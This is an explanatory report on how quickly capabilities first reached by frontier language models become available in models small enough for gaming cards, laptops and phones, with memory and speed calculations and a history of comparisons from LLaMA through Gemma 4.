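# How long frontier AI capability takes to run cheaply or on consumer hardware

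## What the lag measures, and what a home computer can hold

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They write one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. They choose each token by running the text so far through billions of numbers, called parameters, that were set during training. The strongest models at any given time, called frontier models, run in data centres, and the public uses them through a website or a paid connection. Some developers instead publish their models' parameters, also known as weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, if the computer has enough memory.

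Since 2023, open-weight models small enough to run on a gaming card, a laptop or a phone have repeatedly matched capability levels that frontier models first reached months or years earlier. The lag is the time from the first public release of any model that reaches a given score to the first release of a model that reaches the same score and runs within a stated hardware limit. It gives a rough idea of how long a capability stays with the few companies that can charge for it, monitor its use or withdraw it.

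For example, suppose a company releases model A, the first to score 70% on some exam, in January 2030. In June another developer publishes the weights of model B, which also scores 70% but needs a server with several hundred gigabytes of memory. In August a hosting company starts selling access to an equally good model at a twentieth of A's price. In March 2031 a third developer publishes model C, which scores 71% and fits on a gaming card with 24 GB.

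The lag for a 24 GB card is 14 months. Open weights took five months and cheap rental took seven, and either figure is easily mistaken for the lag. These events are just as distinct for real models. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters that anyone could download. At full precision, it is too large for any laptop. A programmer known as antirez compressed it to 80.8 GB, which fits on a 128 GB laptop but not on a gaming card.

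### The choices behind a figure

The measured lag depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes scores for frontier models and for models that fit on one gaming card. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, led its frontier list on two measures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4o scored 49%, and Microsoft's Phi 4, with 15 billion parameters, passed it seven months later with 57.5%. On LMArena, which rates models by having people vote between two anonymous models' answers, GPT-4o has a score of 1,343. The first model small enough for a 24 GB card to beat that was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which reached 1,363 in March 2025, ten months after GPT-4o.

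The measured lag also depends on what counts as a match. Counting to the first model that passes the score, as above, lets one lucky or specially tuned model set the date. Epoch AI instead fits one straight line to the best frontier scores over time and another to the best small-model scores, then averages the distance between the two lines. This method is steadier, but it doesn't date any particular capability or remove the tuning problem. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for specific benchmarks, which would make the lag in real use somewhat longer.

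Testers also tend to score the full-precision model on a server, while people at home run a compressed copy. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the compressed copy typically loses 1 to 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. The same post gives the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 a score of 46 on that index, so a compressed copy would probably score 43 to 45. If the full-precision model matches a frontier model with only a point to spare, the compressed copy may fall short.

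The hardware limit can change during the period measured. Epoch AI allows models of up to 28 billion parameters for the period when the 24 GB RTX 4090 was Nvidia's top gaming card, and up to 40 billion after the 32 GB RTX 5090 replaced it, so some of the catching-up in its data comes from the newer card's larger memory. The Hugging Face post avoids this by following the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose memory stayed at 128 GB from 2024 to 2026.

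This report measures the lag from public release, because outsiders can check that date. Laboratories hold stronger models internally before releasing them, and sometimes don't release them at all, so measuring from the first internal result would show a longer lag. Public release dates can also be ambiguous. Epoch AI's list of frontier models starts with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but OpenAI first released GPT-4 that March, so the choice of date changes any lag behind GPT-4 by three months.

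### What has to fit in memory

A model runs at full speed only if all of it fits in fast memory. On a gaming card, that is the card's own memory (VRAM), and on Apple's laptops it is a single pool that the processor and graphics chip share. This memory must hold the weights, a store called the KV cache, and some working space for the software.

Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. In that form Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters that Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026, takes up 54.7 GB, more than any gaming card holds. Quantization shrinks it by rounding every parameter to fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so the software splits the parameters into small blocks and stores with each block a scale factor, which stretches the 16 values over the range that the block actually needs. The scale factors take a little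 space of their own, and Epoch AI assumes an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter for a 4-bit model. Some formats spend more, because they keep the more sensitive layers at higher precision. Popular AI (2026), in *Qwen3.8-27B requirements*, puts the standard 4-bit file at about 17.1 GB, or 0.63 bytes per parameter. (The site earns a commission on graphics cards, but the file size is easy to check.)

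The KV cache holds the model's record of the conversation. To choose the next token, each layer of the model compares the current position with every earlier token. Recomputing all of those tokens each time would be very slow, so the software keeps two sets of numbers for each of them: a key, which the comparison uses, and a value, which carries what that token contributes. The size follows from the design of the model:

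cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

For a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, *How much VRAM do you need to run an LLM locally?* works this out as 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 1,000 × 2, or about 328 MB for every thousand tokens and 2.62 GB for 8,000. The number of key-value heads is where designers can save most. A layer makes many comparisons in parallel, and older models kept a separate key for each one, while most newer models let several comparisons share a key. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), a programmer's post on the limits of running models, compares Mistral 7B, where four comparisons share each key, with the similar Llama 7B, where none do. At 4,096 tokens Mistral needs 0.5 GiB of cache and Llama needs 2 GiB. (A GiB, or gibibyte, is about 7% larger than a GB.)

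For the two gaming cards, Epoch AI allows 2 GiB for the software and 6.6 GiB for a cache of 8,000 tokens, leaving the rest for the weights. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens of output, which Epoch AI estimates would need a 15 GiB cache. The last three rows below apply the same calculation to that case.

| | 24 GB card | 32 GB card |
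|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 22.37 GiB | 29.80 GiB |
| Left for weights after 2 GiB overhead and 6.6 GiB cache | 13.8 GiB | 21.2 GiB |
| Parameters at 0.54 bytes each | about 27 billion | about 40 billion |
| Cache at 20,000 tokens | 15 GiB | 15 GiB |
| Left for weights | 5.4 GiB | 12.8 GiB |
| Parameters at 0.54 bytes each | about 11 billion | about 25 billion |

By these estimates, a long context more than halves the size of the model that the smaller card can hold. The real reduction is smaller, because a smaller model also keeps a smaller cache, and two other details suggest that the estimates are conservative. Epoch AI converts the cards' memory from decimal gigabytes, but *LLM inference speed of light* points out that manufacturers size memory in powers of two, so a 24 GB card should hold 24 GiB. That correction alone raises the 8,000-token limits to about 31 and 47 billion parameters.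 Epoch AI's cache figure is also high for current designs. It is more than two and a half times what the much larger Llama 3 model needs, even though Epoch AI stores each number in half as many bits.

Qwen3.8-27B departs from the assumption even further. Only 16 of its 64 layers keep a cache that grows with the text, and the others keep a running summary. By the formula above, with 4 key-value heads of 256 numbers at 16 bits, the cache for 20,000 tokens takes about 1.3 GB. With 17.1 GB of weights and 2 GiB of overhead, the total is around 20.5 GB. So in 2026 a 27-billion-parameter model fits on a 24 GB card with room for a long chain of reasoning, whereas Epoch AI's sum would allow only 11 billion parameters. The limits of 27 and 40 billion are still the right ones for interpreting Epoch AI's results, but they are rough, and newer designs tend to allow larger models.

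### Why memory also sets the speed

A model that fits can still be too slow to use. For every token it writes, the computer has to read all the weights from memory, plus the cache, and it does very little with each number it reads: one multiplication and one addition. Chips calculate far faster than they can fetch. The RTX 4090 can do about 82 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so most of its arithmetic capacity sits idle while it waits for data. For a single user this gives a simple ceiling:

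tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so one with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits reads about 40 GB per token. Apple's M4 Max laptop chip reads memory at 546 GB/s, which limits it to a little under 14 tokens a second. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives 8 to 12 in practice, which is bearable for a short chat. A reasoning model of this size that writes 20,000 tokens before it answers would need 24 minutes even at the maximum speed.

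How close a machine gets to the ceiling depends on the software and the chip. *LLM inference speed of light* reports reaching about 90% of it with Mistral 7B on an RTX 4090, and about 65% on the main processor of a MacBook Air. Quantization speeds up generation as well as saving storage, because the chip moves fewer bytes per token, as SemiAnalysis' *Memory bound vs compute bound* also notes. Data centres largely avoid the limit by reading the weights once and applying them to 64 or more people's requests together, which helps explain why renting a model can cost so little.

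Long conversations also slow a model down, because the chip has to read the cache as well as the weights. On Apple's M4 Max and M5 Max, speed falls by 30 to 50% beyond about 10,000 tokens. Cohere's 35-billion-parameter model, Command-R, is an extreme case because its attention heads share no keys, which makes its cache larger. At 100,000 tokens, its 4-bit weights take about 20 GB and its cache 65 GB, so reading the cache takes roughly three quarters of the time.

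Mixture of experts also raises the speed ceiling, by reducing how many parameters the chip reads for each token. Each layer of such a model holds many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion per token. That is under 3 GB to read, so the formula would allow nearly 200 tokens a second on an M4 Max. The laptop actually generates 40 to 60, so something other than reading the weights must be limiting its speed, but it is still about five times as fast as with the dense 70-billion-parameter model.

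None of this saves memory, because the router may pick any expert for the next token, so all of them have to be loaded. gpt-oss-120B takes 63 GB, which fits in a large laptop's memory but not on any gaming card. Epoch AI requires the whole model to fit on the card, and acknowledges that this rule disadvantages mixture-of-experts models, which do better than dense models with the same number of active parameters and worse than dense models with the same total. A user can move part of a model into the computer's ordinary memory, or compress it below 4 bits per parameter, with some loss of speed or quality. Epoch AI expects that accepting those losses would modestly shorten the measured lag.

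### What people actually own

The cards and laptops in these calculations are at the top of the market. In November 2026, only 2.32% of the computers in Valve's monthly survey of users of its game store, Steam, had 24 GB of graphics memory, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). The survey's figures for the middle tiers may also overstate how much memory a typical gaming card has. HotHardware suspected that integrated graphics, which borrow the computer's main memory, accounted for much of the 25.90% share that an earlier survey reported for 16 GB.

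A shortage of memory chips is also reducing the memory in ordinary devices. Notebookcheck reports that laptops with 8 GB are replacing the 16 GB standard, and Club386's *8GB laptops may become the new norm, due to RAM shortage* cites a similar forecast from the market researcher TrendForce. High-end phones are settling on 12 GB as 16 GB becomes rarer, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026). An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits with 8,000 tokens of context needs about 5.5 GB. On a phone with 8 GB, that leaves about 2.5 GB for the operating system and every other app, so a model of 4 billion parameters or fewer is more realistic.

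Apple (2026) sells laptops with more memory than any gaming card, but they read it more slowly. Slow memory limits the speed of Apple's cheaper machines, whose specifications Tsai (2026) collected in *MacBook Pro (M6, 2026)*. By the formula above, Qwen3.8-27B can generate at most about 10 tokens a second on the 32 GB base MacBook Pro and 59 on an RTX 4090.

| Hardware in 2026 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Source |
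|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 4 GB entry-level, 8 GB mid-range, 12 GB high-end; average 8.5 GB | | TrendForce |
| Ordinary mid-range laptop | 8 or 16 GB, shifting towards 8 GB | | Club386 |
| Base MacBook Pro (M6) | 16 GB; 24 or 32 GB as options | 153 GB/s; 170 GB/s for the options | Tsai |
| Top laptop (M5 Pro, M5 Max) | up to 64 GB; up to 128 GB | up to 307 GB/s; up to 614 GB/s | Apple |
| Graphics memory of Steam users | 8 GB: 35%; 12 GB: 21%; 16 GB: 17%; 24 GB: 2% | | HardverFokusz.hu |
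| Top gaming cards (RTX 4090, RTX 5090) | 24 GB; 32 GB | 1,008 GB/s for the RTX 4090 | Epoch AI; *LLM inference speed of light* |

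## ChatGPT's level on a laptop, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which the public could not download. OpenAI's earlier GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and a model of that size would take about 95 GB even with 4-bit quantization. By April 2024, Microsoft was presenting Phi-3-mini, a model small enough to run on a phone, as a rival to GPT-3.5.

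Whether a small model rivals ChatGPT depends on whether it is judged by blind votes, in which people choose between its answers and ChatGPT's, or by test scores. The usual test in these years was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which GPT-3.5 scored about 70%. In 2023 people seemed to choose several small models' answers about as often as ChatGPT's, but those models scored far lower on tests.

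The programmer Simon Willison kept public notes on the models he could run at home during this period. He wrote in *I can now run a GPT-4 class model on my laptop* (2024) that all his experiments up to then had used the same machine, a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory that he got in January 2023. The improvement he saw therefore came from better models and software.

### LLaMA and llama.cpp

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta's paper on the models, *LLaMA* (2023), reports that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 on most tests. Meta gave the weights only to people who accepted terms that ruled out commercial use. Within a few days someone posted an unofficial download link on the project's public code page, and anyone could then get the weights.

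On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a free program for running LLaMA on a MacBook with 4-bit weights. At 4 bits the 7-billion-parameter model takes 4 GB and the 13-billion-parameter model just under 8 GB. In *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models*, Willison (2023) described running the smaller model that night and the larger one the next morning. (Stable Diffusion is an image generator that people had been able to run at home since August 2022.) Willison had expected to wait a few more years to run a GPT-3-class model on his own hardware.

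Over the next two days, other people ran the 7-billion-parameter model on much weaker machines. A Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer with 4 GB of memory, took about 10 seconds per token. A Google Pixel 6 phone took 26 seconds per token, so a 100-token reply would have needed about 43 minutes.

LLaMA ran fast enough on the MacBook, but it could only continue a text. Meta's instructions told users to phrase a prompt so that the answer they wanted was its natural continuation. Unlike ChatGPT, LLaMA had not been trained further to follow instructions. The model on Willison's laptop in March 2023 was therefore roughly equivalent to GPT-3, a model from 2020, rather than to ChatGPT.

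### Why Alpaca and Vicuna looked like ChatGPT

Researchers at Stanford University supplied the missing training almost at once. They paid OpenAI about $500 to have text-davinci-003, a model that already followed instructions, write 52,000 examples of requests and answers. Training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on those examples took three hours and cost less than $100. They announced the resulting model, Alpaca, on 13 March.

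In Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), the five student authors compared the model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89, but the judges had built the model, the prompts were everyday ones such as writing emails, and the comparison was not with ChatGPT. Willison also pointed out that the students had probably tested the 13 GB full-precision model, while people at home were running the 4 GB copy.

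Vicuna followed on 30 March. LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and other universities, trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, for around $300. They used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, to grade both models' answers to 80 questions on a scale of 10. Vicuna scored 638 points in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

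The title of LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) claims "90% ChatGPT quality", with an asterisk leading to a note that the evaluation was "fun and non-scientific". The percentage also makes Vicuna and ChatGPT look closer than they were, because GPT-4 graded the answers generously. Plain LLaMA, which had not been trained to answer questions, still scored 513 points, an average of 6.4 out of 10.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, most of them also at Berkeley, tested whether imitations of this kind had really caught up with ChatGPT. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations. About 70 crowd workers then compared these imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, again without knowing which model wrote which answer. The workers rated the imitation's answer as equal to ChatGPT's or better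 roughly 70% of the time.

The researchers also gave the models tests with right and wrong answers: MMLU, short programming tasks, and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The imitations scored no better on any of them than the LLaMA models they started from, and sometimes scored worse. The table gives the scores on Natural Questions.

| Training after LLaMA | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
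|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions in the style of the test, answered by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |
| *ChatGPT itself, for comparison* | 31 | 31 |

The imitations had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation's answer to a question about two machine-learning algorithms had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but was completely wrong. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily miss that. GPT-4 showed the same pattern as the crowd workers when used as a judge, which is a reason to distrust Vicuna's 92% as well.

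Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict ordinary text. Their ChatGPT data was perhaps a thousandth the size of the pretraining data. Data on that scale can teach a model how to present what it already knows, but adds little knowledge. The third row of the table shows that a narrow skill is much easier to copy, though in that case the training questions closely resembled the test questions.

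They also acknowledged that ChatGPT might have seen some of the test questions in training, which would exaggerate its lead. That could explain part of the gap, but not why the imitations did no better than plain LLaMA. They advised developers of open models to build better base models, meaning models straight out of pretraining.

### Better base models

Mistral AI, a French company, released Mistral 7B on 26 September 2023 under a licence that allowed commercial use. The paper *Mistral 7B* (2023) reports that the model scored 60.1% on MMLU and beat Meta's Llama 2 13B on every test. Its MMLU score was still about ten points below GPT-3.5's. By December Willison had it running on his iPhone.

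On 8 December Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model with 47 billion parameters, of which it uses 13 billion for each token. Willison ran a 36 GB copy on a Mac (*Many options for running Mistral models in your terminal using LLM*, 2023). Stored at 4 bits per parameter, the model would take around 25 GB, slightly too much for a 24 GB gaming card, but it would fit comfortably on his laptop.

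Mixtral matched GPT-3.5 on both criteria. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024) reports the company's own tests, in which Mixtral scored 70.6% on MMLU against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, it scored 8.30 against 8.32. On 22 December, LMSYS's public ranking, the forerunner of today's LMArena, used votes from outside the company to rate Mixtral at 1,121 and the best version of GPT-3.5 at 1,117. Under the rating formula, a 4-point lead means winning about 50.6% of the votes. Voters can be swayed by style, as the crowd workers were, but Mixtral's test scores had risen too.

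Meta's Llama 3 8B, released on 18 April 2024, reduced the memory needed to what an ordinary laptop has. In *Options for accessing Llama 3 from the terminal using LLM* (2024), Willison reported that it was a 4.34 GB download and needed 8 GB of memory. He found it "pretty limited in capability" and preferred the 70-billion-parameter version, which he could run only after closing most of his other programs.

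Phi-3-mini came out within days of Llama 3. It has 3.8 billion parameters and takes up about 1.8 GB at 4 bits. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a speed of more than 12 tokens a second on an iPhone 14 with no internet connection. In March 2023, a phone had taken 26 seconds to produce one token, but it was an older phone running a larger model on days-old software, so the comparison favors Phi-3-mini. Still, a phone could now produce text about as fast as people read it.

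Microsoft ran Phi-3-mini, the other open models and GPT-3.5 through the same in-house tests. The table gives percentage scores on MMLU, GSM-8K (school maths problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and TriviaQA (general knowledge).

| Model | Released | Size at 4 bits | MMLU | GSM-8K | HumanEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | about 4 GB | 61.7 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 75.2 |
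| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | about 25 GB | 70.5 | 64.7 | 37.8 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 4.3 GB | 66.5 | 77.4 | 60.4 | 67.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | April 2024 | 1.8 GB | 68.8 | 82.5 | 58.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (version 1106) | November 2023 | not public | 71.4 | 78.1 | 62.2 | 85.8 |

Phi-3-mini beat GPT-3.5 on 5 of the 20 academic tests in the main comparison, and by 8.38 to 8.35 on MT-Bench. Most of its losses were by a few points, but on TriviaQA it was 22 points behind GPT-3.5, and behind even Mistral 7B. Part of that gap came from Microsoft's choice to filter facts, such as the results of individual football matches, out of the training data to leave more of a small model's capacity for reasoning.

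Microsoft tested Phi-3-mini itself and had an interest in the result, but it left out a change to the prompt format that it had found raised the model's scores on many tests. The scores may still make the model look better than it is in use. Microsoft chose the training text for its educational level and added text written by other language models, so the data may have been closer to exam questions than ordinary conversations are. Willison, who ran a 2.2 GB copy on his Mac, wrote in *microsoft/Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct-gguf* (2024) that it felt similar to much larger 7-billion-parameter models, but he did not compare it with ChatGPT.

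Phi-3-mini also qualifies the conclusion of *The False Promise*, because text from stronger models did help a small model. But Microsoft used that text in pretraining, along with trillions of tokens of filtered web pages. Gudibande and colleagues had said that matching ChatGPT broadly would take imitation data on something closer to that scale.

### Twelve months or seventeen

On 23 April 2024, 16 months and 24 days after ChatGPT's release, Willison noted that Phi-3-mini was out. The figure of about 17 months is therefore correct for the dates, but the match between the two models is less exact.

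First, Microsoft tested against version 1106, a November 2023 update, rather than the model that launched ChatGPT. Voters preferred the June version, which scored 1,112 against 1,074 for version 1106 in the ranking Willison copied in December 2023, so Phi-3-mini would probably have found it harder to win votes against the June version. The choice of version makes little difference on MT-Bench, where the June version scored 8.39 and the March version only 7.94. Second, Phi-3-mini scored slightly below GPT-3.5 on MMLU. Third, Microsoft measured speed on the 4-bit copy but gave only one set of test scores, presumably for the full-precision model.

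In human votes on chat responses, Mixtral, which runs on a 64 GB laptop, matched ChatGPT just over 12 months after ChatGPT's release. A model that runs on a phone did so after about 17 months, if GPT-4's grades on MT-Bench are a fair substitute for human votes.

Mistral AI's figures put Mixtral 0.6 points ahead of GPT-3.5 on MMLU, which again gives a lag of 12 months for the laptop, but Microsoft's figures put it 0.9 points behind. Differences that small depend on the testing procedure. Mixtral's GSM-8K score, for example, was 58.4% in one of Mistral AI's comparisons, 64.7% in Microsoft's, and 74.4% in another Mistral AI comparison that gave it more worked examples and several attempts at each question. The model that ran on a phone after 17 months scored 2.6 points below GPT-3.5 on MMLU. Phi-3-small, a 7-billion-parameter model in the same *Phi-3 Technical Report*, passed GPT-3.5 with 75.7%,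 but at 4 bits it would take about 4 GB of memory, which suits a laptop with 8 GB better than a phone.

Counting Alpaca or Vicuna as a match for ChatGPT would have put the lag at three and a half or four months. People claimed at the time that these models matched it, based on small comparisons that mostly rewarded style.

These models are obsolete as of late 2026. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (2026), Willison described running Qwen3.8-27B on a newer MacBook with 128 GB of memory, at 15 to 30 tokens a second. It could write working code, search through a software project to answer questions about its code, and mark the pelicans in a photograph. He estimated that it would have competed with the best commercial models a year earlier. An 8 GB phone is still limited to models of about Phi-3-mini's size, but those now include reasoning models such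 as Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking (2025).

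## GPT-4's level on a gaming card, a laptop and a phone

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and has never disclosed its size, but Epoch AI lists an estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters. At about 4 bits each, they would take up about 970 GB, some 40 times what a 24 GB gaming card can hold.

A model small enough to run on a gaming card reached GPT-4's level about 15 months after GPT-4's release. A 64 GB laptop could run that model too, although the best-known claim of GPT-4's level on a laptop came 21 months after the release. Models that run on phones took 27 to 29 months, depending on the measure. The models behind the 15-month and 27-month figures still scored at least ten points below GPT-4 on the MMLU exam.

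Epoch AI's comparison with gaming cards uses OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 rather than the March 2023 original. The original scores higher on nearly every test listed on both Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* and *GPT-4 (Jun 2023)* pages, so it is a little harder to match.

### The gaming card

The table compares both versions with the first two small models that arguably matched them. The last column is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

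| Model | Available from | GPQA Diamond | LMArena | MMLU | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March version | 14 March 2023 | 36% | | 86% | 122 |
| GPT-4, June version | 13 June 2023 | 31% | 1,275 | 82% | 120 |
| Phi-3 Medium, 14 billion parameters | 21 May 2024 | 33% | 1,201 | | |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 24 June 2024 | 36% | 1,286 | 76% | 122 |

Phi-3 Medium, a larger model in the same family as the Phi-3-mini that ran on a phone, was the first to pass the June version on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI dates it to 23 April 2024, ten months after the June version and 13 months after the March release. But Microsoft released only the smallest model of the family that day. Microsoft said in *Introducing Phi-3* that the medium one would be available "in the coming weeks", and Microsoft (2024) announced on 21 May that it was available. Counting from that date, the lags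 are 11 and 14 months.

The match between Phi-3 Medium and GPT-4 is weak. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions with four options each, so guessing every time would score about 25%. Phi-3 Medium's two-point lead is four questions, and luck alone could easily move either score by three points. Phi-3 Medium also scored below the 36% of GPT-4's March version. In LMArena's blind votes it was 74 rating points behind GPT-4, so voters would choose its answer about 40% of the time.

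Google's Gemma 2 27B has a better claim to GPT-4's level. It came out 12 months after the June version of GPT-4 and is rated 1,286 to that version's 1,275, which corresponds to winning about 52% of votes between the two. According to Epoch AI's *Gemma 2 27B*, it also equals the original March version on GPQA Diamond and on the Capabilities Index, so the lag should run from March, making it 15 months. The vote gives 15 months too, if the March version would have had about the same rating as the June one.

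At 4 bits, Gemma 2's weights take about 14.6 GB, which is just within Epoch AI's limit for a 24 GB card. An RTX 4090 could run it at no more than about 70 tokens a second, which is much faster than people read. It got 24% of MMLU questions wrong, compared with 14% for GPT-4. MMLU depends heavily on remembered facts, which small models have little room to store.

Clearly beating GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, rather than tying it, took longer. Mistral AI's 22-billion-parameter Mistral Small 2 scored 38% in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4's release. Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 57.5% that December, after 21 months, a margin over GPT-4 too large to be due to chance.

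### The laptop

On 9 December 2024, Willison wrote that Meta's new Llama 3.3 70B was "a genuinely GPT-4 class" model that ran on his 64 GB MacBook Pro. That was just under 21 months after GPT-4's release.

Willison had three reasons for the label. One was that Meta claimed the model performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B, which is far too large for a laptop. Willison already considered the 405B model GPT-4's equal, and OpenAI's *simple-evals* results support him. They put it within two points of the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo on MMLU, GPQA, a set of competition maths problems and the programming test HumanEval.

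He also checked LiveBench, an independent collection of tests designed to keep its questions out of models' training data. Llama 3.3 averaged 49.78, against 49.83 for the same GPT-4 Turbo and 48.51 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Willison pointed out that Llama 3.3 also ranked first among all the models on LiveBench's instruction-following tests, which probably raised its average.

Finally, he tried the model himself. When he asked for a letter to the mayor of Half Moon Bay, a small town in California, it addressed the letter to someone who had been mayor until 2017. On its first attempt, it wrote a working web page that displays every thumbnail image of a YouTube video, although he had got a better one by going back and forth with Claude. Its drawing of a pelican on a bicycle was an oval and some grey circles. These prompts are a fair sample of what one programmer wanted from a model, but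 he didn't run them on GPT-4 for comparison.

The 4-bit file was 42 GB, and the first time Willison ran the model, it used up all the memory and crashed his computer. It worked once he had closed his browser and code editor. A slightly smaller format peaked at 40 GB of memory and generated 8.7 tokens a second, so the 723-token pelican drawing took 83 seconds. It read prompts at 49 tokens a second, so it would take about a minute to read a four- or five-page document before it began to answer. The LiveBench score is for the full-precision model, and he expected his compressed copy to do somewhat worse.

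The 21-month lag is to a higher level than the original GPT-4's, because Willison was comparing Llama 3.3 with the GPT-4 models of 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 scored 49.3% on GPQA, against 36% for the original, and Llama 3.3 came out eight months after it. An earlier laptop-sized model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, reached that level in September 2024, five months after GPT-4 Turbo. It scored 50.63 in the same LiveBench table, and its weights are only slightly larger than Llama 3.3's.

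For the original GPT-4, the laptop's lag is about the same as the gaming card's, since a 64 GB laptop can hold any model that a 24 GB card can. Willison ran Gemma 2 27B on his Mac on 2 July 2024. In *gemma-2-27b-it-llamafile*, Willison (2024) wrote that the 20.5 GB download "works great" and that the model, then 12th in LMSYS's public ranking, was close to GPT-4 class. The laptop may have been slightly ahead of the card. Epoch AI scores Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released on 7 June 2024, level with the original GPT-4 on the Capabilities Index, and at 4 bits it needs about 39 GB, which fits on the laptop but not the card. Meta's Llama 3 70B, which Willison ran in April, was one place below Gemma 2 in the ranking and might also have passed the June version of GPT-4. If it did, the lag would be 13 months.

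### The phone

Phones have far less memory, so they reached GPT-4's level about a year later. In mid-2025 Google released Gemma 3n E4B, a model designed for phones. According to Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n*, it can run in as little as 3 GB of memory and was the first model with fewer than 10 billion parameters to score over 1,300 on LMArena. If that rating is on the same scale as Epoch AI's 1,275 for the June version of GPT-4, a phone model passed GPT-4 in blind votes about 27 months after GPT-4's first release.

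In April 2026 Google followed it with Gemma 4 E4B, and a week later the investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote that it "matches GPT-4o and runs entirely on your phone". GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so Tunguz put the lag for phones at 23 months. He also wrote that a capability that had needed 1.8 trillion parameters now needed 4 billion, a 450-fold compression.

Both numbers used to get the 450 are wrong for this comparison. The 1.8 trillion is an estimate for the 2023 GPT-4, not GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. The 4 billion is Google's "effective" size for E4B, which Google DeepMind's model card puts more precisely at 4.5 billion, out of 8 billion parameters in total. The remaining parameters are in large tables that give each layer its own small set of numbers for every possible token. The model looks up only a few entries for each token, so these parameters take up storage but slow the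 model down very little.

The claim about capability rests mainly on HumanEval, the test in Tunguz's chart. It consists of 164 short Python functions to write and has been public since 2021, so a 2026 model may well have been trained on the problems and their solutions. Also, once a model scores near 90%, a further point or two doesn't show that it is better. In OpenAI's table, GPT-4o scores 91.0%, while o3, a much stronger reasoning model from 2025, scores 87.4%, and the small GPT-4o mini scores 87.2%.

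According to a footnote to the post, E4B also matches or beats GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and two sets of maths problems. Google DeepMind's model card gives a score for GPQA Diamond, but none for HumanEval or either maths set. The next table compares the two Google phone models with GPT-4 and GPT-4o where figures are available.

| Measure | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Gemma 3n E4B (2025) | Gemma 4 E4B (April 2026) |
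|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 67% | 91% | 75% | at GPT-4o's level, according to Tunguz |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36% | 50% | 24% | 59% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 86% | 87% | 65% | |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | | 74% | | 69% |
| LMArena (blind votes) | 1,275 (June version) | 1,343 | over 1,300 | |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, late 2026 | 7 | 7 | | 5 |

The figures for Gemma 3n, apart from its rating, come from *Model Comparison* on LLM Stats, a site that collects published scores. Gemma 3n beat the original GPT-4 at writing short programs, but its 24% on the science questions is no better than guessing. Voters apparently preferred its answers to GPT-4's even though it knew much less.

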